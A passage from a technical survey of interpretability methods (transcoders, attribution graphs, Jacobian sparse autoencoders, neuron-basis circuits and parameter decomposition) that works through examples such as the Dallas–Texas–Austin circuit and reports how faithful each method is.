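Gurnee and colleagues then removed the selected heads and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when random heads were removed. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. They conclude that these heads mostly affect the lens contents rather than the output directly, but other heads could also have compensated and kept the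 output stable.

The effect was much larger when the model had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted into its hidden states. Its success rate fell from 54% to 9% without the selected heads but didn't fall without the random ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads help carry the concepts in the lens. The search used lens vectors to select heads, so it could easily have missed heads that carry concepts that have no one-token name.

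## Can linear maps between sparse features give both the function and its parts?

A single MLP layer or attention head usually does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can show which components matter without showing what they compute. Neurons are smaller, but many also respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

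To get around this, researchers train a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a list of features. Only a small share of the features are active on any one token, which makes them easier to interpret. If the features also affect one another linearly, the matrix of those effects could describe both the function and its parts.

### Replacing an MLP with features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes an activation as a long list of features and reconstructs the activation from the few that are active. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, explain why this isn't enough for tracing circuits. SAEs can describe an MLP's input and output, but getting from one description to the other still means passing through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons. They therefore use transcoders, which take the MLP's input x and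 predict its output y:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D f.

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations f. A transcoder has much the same form as an MLP, but few of its features are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_E), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_D), which it adds to the residual stream. If one feature has decoder vector d and a feature in a later layer at the same position has encoder vector e, each unit of the first feature's activation adds e·d to the second feature's input. Ignoring normalisation, e·d is the same in every prompt.

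Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea to several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP in that layer and in every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k up to and including ℓ,

where a(k) is the list of feature activations in layer k. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

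### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model that can run on any text. With 10 million features, its top prediction matched that of the original 18-layer model in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

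Half is still too low for explaining particular answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as a fixed vector, called an error node. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model reproduces all the original model's activations and logits on that prompt.

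As with the detached Jacobian, this exactness follows from the construction. Error nodes would make up the difference even if the transcoder were untrained. Unlike the detached Jacobian, the local replacement model keeps one kind of nonlinearity. Each feature outputs zero below a threshold, so it can turn on or off when its inputs change.

### How to compute an edge

An attribution graph connects the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from a source feature with activation a to a target feature is

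edge = a × Σ eᵀ J(ℓ) d(ℓ),

summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's. Here d(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e is the target's encoder vector, and J(ℓ) is the Jacobian between the two places with MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation held fixed. J(ℓ) includes every path through the residual stream and the attention heads' values. Paths through MLPs appear in the graph as chains of several edges.

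Suppose a feature at an earlier token has an activation of 2. For each unit of activation, its decoder vectors add (1, 0) to the residual stream in layer 1 and (0, 1) in layer 2. The target is a layer-3 feature at the last token with the encoder vector (3, 1). A single head, in layer 3, connects the two positions. It has an attention weight of 0.5 and copies vectors unchanged. Per unit of activation, the decoder vectors contribute 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the edge weight is 2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 4.

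The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the source contributes 4, another feature contributes −1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 3.5. With a threshold of 2, the target is active at 3.5. Halving the source's activation reduces the total to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the target's activation falls to 0 rather than 1.5. The map between features is linear, but the whole chain is linear only while the same features stay active.

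A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. For each node, they then multiply the edges along every path to the output and add up the products to get its influence. Keeping the nodes with the most influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. Because the calculation uses absolute values, opposing effects don't cancel. If a node has two inputs of +5 and −4, they count as 5/9 and 4/9 of the influence on it, although they add up to only 1.

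### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers labelled the active features from texts that activate them, then grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations are partly right.

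They then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model produced other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and added the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento".

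When a one-step and a two-step algorithm would give the same answers, this kind of swap can show which one the model uses, while an end-to-end map can't. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

The Jacobian lens supports similar swaps without a transcoder, though. For this prompt, the graph adds an account of where "Texas" comes from and which later features it affects. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

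### How much of the model survives?

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top token, 18-layer model | 50% |
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5%, with 88 active features per token |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 active features per token |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction of perturbation effects, one layer later | About 0.8 |

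The reconstruction errors are averages over layers, and their importance varies widely between prompts. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

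The last two rows of the table are tests of whether the graph predicts the effects of changes. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same perturbation in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, but they diverged quickly over further layers, especially in magnitude. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators are part of the reason. This is a serious limitation for computations spread over many layers, because the predictions have to hold across all of them.

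Some of the agreement is also automatic. When the researchers change a feature and hold attention fixed, its direct effect on the next feature is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, since both come from the same vectors. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the change then spreads along the rest of the predicted chain. The researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the answer changes, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

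Training a transcoder takes much more compute than the maps in earlier sections. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,840 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. Others can then reuse the trained transcoder for any prompt. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open library for building these graphs.

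### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention keeps the value route and drops the pattern route, so the graphs show what moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Sometimes choosing where to attend is the main part of the computation. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed the same word, "Aunt". The graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" features promote the answer "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

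Ge and colleagues had already proposed a second step for such cases. Before the softmax, the attention score between positions i and j is a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) = Σ f_p(i) f_q(j) w(p, q).

The weight w(p, q) depends only on the two decoder vectors and the head's query and key matrices. One example from GPT-2 Small uses a sentence in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", one feature promotes the letter "M". A single feature for the earlier "M" supplied 35% of the promoting feature's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33%, mostly through one head. The feature pairs that contributed most to that head's attention score combined a "Web" feature at the second occurrence with a feature at "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". The "Aunt Sally" graph lacks this explanation.

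The number of feature pairs is the main obstacle. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. The decomposition also explains only the attention scores, not the attention weights. A feature pair that adds 3 to a token's score can greatly increase the attention that token receives or hardly change it, depending on the other tokens' scores.

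Ge and colleagues describe their graphs as strictly linear once the attention scores are known. They can calculate how much of an output a circuit explains, and they avoid triggering backup behaviour because they don't ablate anything. But the calculation is done within the graph, so it can't show whether the original model would respond to a change as the graph does.

### Do the same connections hold on other prompts?

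An attribution graph describes one prompt. For a more general map, Ameisen and colleagues compute a virtual weight for each pair of features. This weight is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. It is the same on every prompt because it covers only the direct path through the residual stream.

Many of the largest virtual weights are meaningless. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers therefore rescale the weights:

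rescaled weight = (virtual weight) × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the earlier and later features. A weight of 5 between features that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the earlier feature averages 20 when the later one is active. This made the connections much easier to interpret, but the statistics can outweigh the model's own weights. The rescaling also removes inhibition when it works perfectly, because a feature that always suppresses another never occurs with it. In Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features that promote declining to answer.

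Restricting the analysis to two-digit addition gave clearer results. A feature that responds to every pair of numbers with a sum of 5 can't get its input directly from separate features for the two numbers. Its input before the threshold would have the form u(x) + v(y), so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too, even though their sums are 4 and 6 rather than 5. Other features therefore have to combine the numbers first, and researchers have found some that do. For example, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5.

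When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. This shows separate parts working together, and no single affine map from the two numbers could reveal those parts.

### Making the connections sparse

Transcoders have few active features, but each feature can still affect many others. To limit the connections between features, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalise the absolute values of the Jacobian from the input features to the output features. The penalty ignores inactive features, so with 32 active features on each side, it covers only 1,024 Jacobian entries.

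They report that this makes the connections much sparser while preserving the model's performance about as well as ordinary SAEs do. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which is some evidence that the method finds learned structure. The original MLP stays in place, so the Jacobian describes the real layer. But the method covers only one MLP at a time, and sparse connections within each layer don't guarantee a sparse map across twenty layers.

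A mixture of linear transforms replaces an MLP with a set of small matrices and switches on a few of them for each input. The output direction of a matrix can vary with the input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction and only changes the length of its output. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle and has to find the next day. One rotation matrix works for all seven days, while a transcoder might need a feature for each. The matrices resemble the locally linear maps in the rest of this field, but they come with explicit gates that determine where each one applies, and these gates also need to be explained.

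### Tracing individual neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether learned features are necessary. They argue that earlier studies used the wrong baseline by comparing SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning. They instead use the neurons' activations before the MLP's last matrix, which are a more natural unit because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits in this basis were about 100 times smaller than circuits in the output coordinates.

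They score neurons with RelP. Much like the detached Jacobian, RelP freezes nonlinear factors, but it also halves the gradient wherever two branches are multiplied. In the earlier SwiGLU example, RelP gives the average of the two exact splits. Dividing the credit equally between the branches in this way is still a convention.

On subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value. RelP was better at finding these neurons, although the researchers tested every circuit on the unmodified model. The connections were less sparse, and a circuit built by selecting connections needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness.

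Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing the activations of five groups altered the top answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not. A single neuron that responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

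A different model and a different set of units gave very similar results, which makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artefact of transcoders. But the researchers knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 remain unexplained.

### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders imitate a layer's behaviour with functions of a different form, so it is hard to relate their features to the layer's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead decompose each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

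Removing, keeping or scaling down subcomponents with an importance of 0, in any combination, should leave the model's output the same. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would treat both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so this method counts both as important. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that damage the output most.

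The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. Keeping only the important ones raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that loss about 8% to 12% of the way through training, so the decomposition loses much of the model's performance. A strong enough adversary could still find damaging combinations of subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160.

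The decomposition balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the standard way. When Braun and colleagues trained and tested both methods on matched objectives, the decomposition was no longer consistently better, although it depended less on the choice of objective.

Its results on attention are more distinctive. The same decomposition applies to query and key matrices, so it can help explain attention scores. The second attention layer has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs to examine. One pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. Neither a graph with frozen attention nor an analysis of one head at a time would fully show this computation. Another pair, concentrated in two heads, links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it". It is not yet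 known whether the number of pairs stays manageable in a much larger model.

### Do features solve the problem or move it?

The units in these graphs are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers group related features by hand, so a function that was spread over many neurons may end up spread over many features. Parameter decomposition seems less prone to this problem. When Braun and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same.

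Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent computations that run through several layers by simplifying them. For one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with transcoders that each cover one layer. In the single-layer version, "Copenhagen" features activated one another over a path of seven steps, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated "Copenhagen" features into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to follow, but if the original model does pass the information back and forth, the graph omits that.

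So these methods recover some distributed computations, at least as a sequence of intermediate concepts. The evidence is best for cases like the Dallas question, where interventions on the original model confirm the steps and an analysis of its neurons finds similar ones. The methods are much less reliable for identifying which layers perform each step, and how. A transcoder can represent the step from Dallas to Texas as one large weight between two features, but it gets that weight by learning to imitate the MLPs, so we still don't know how the MLPs' neurons retrieve the fact.
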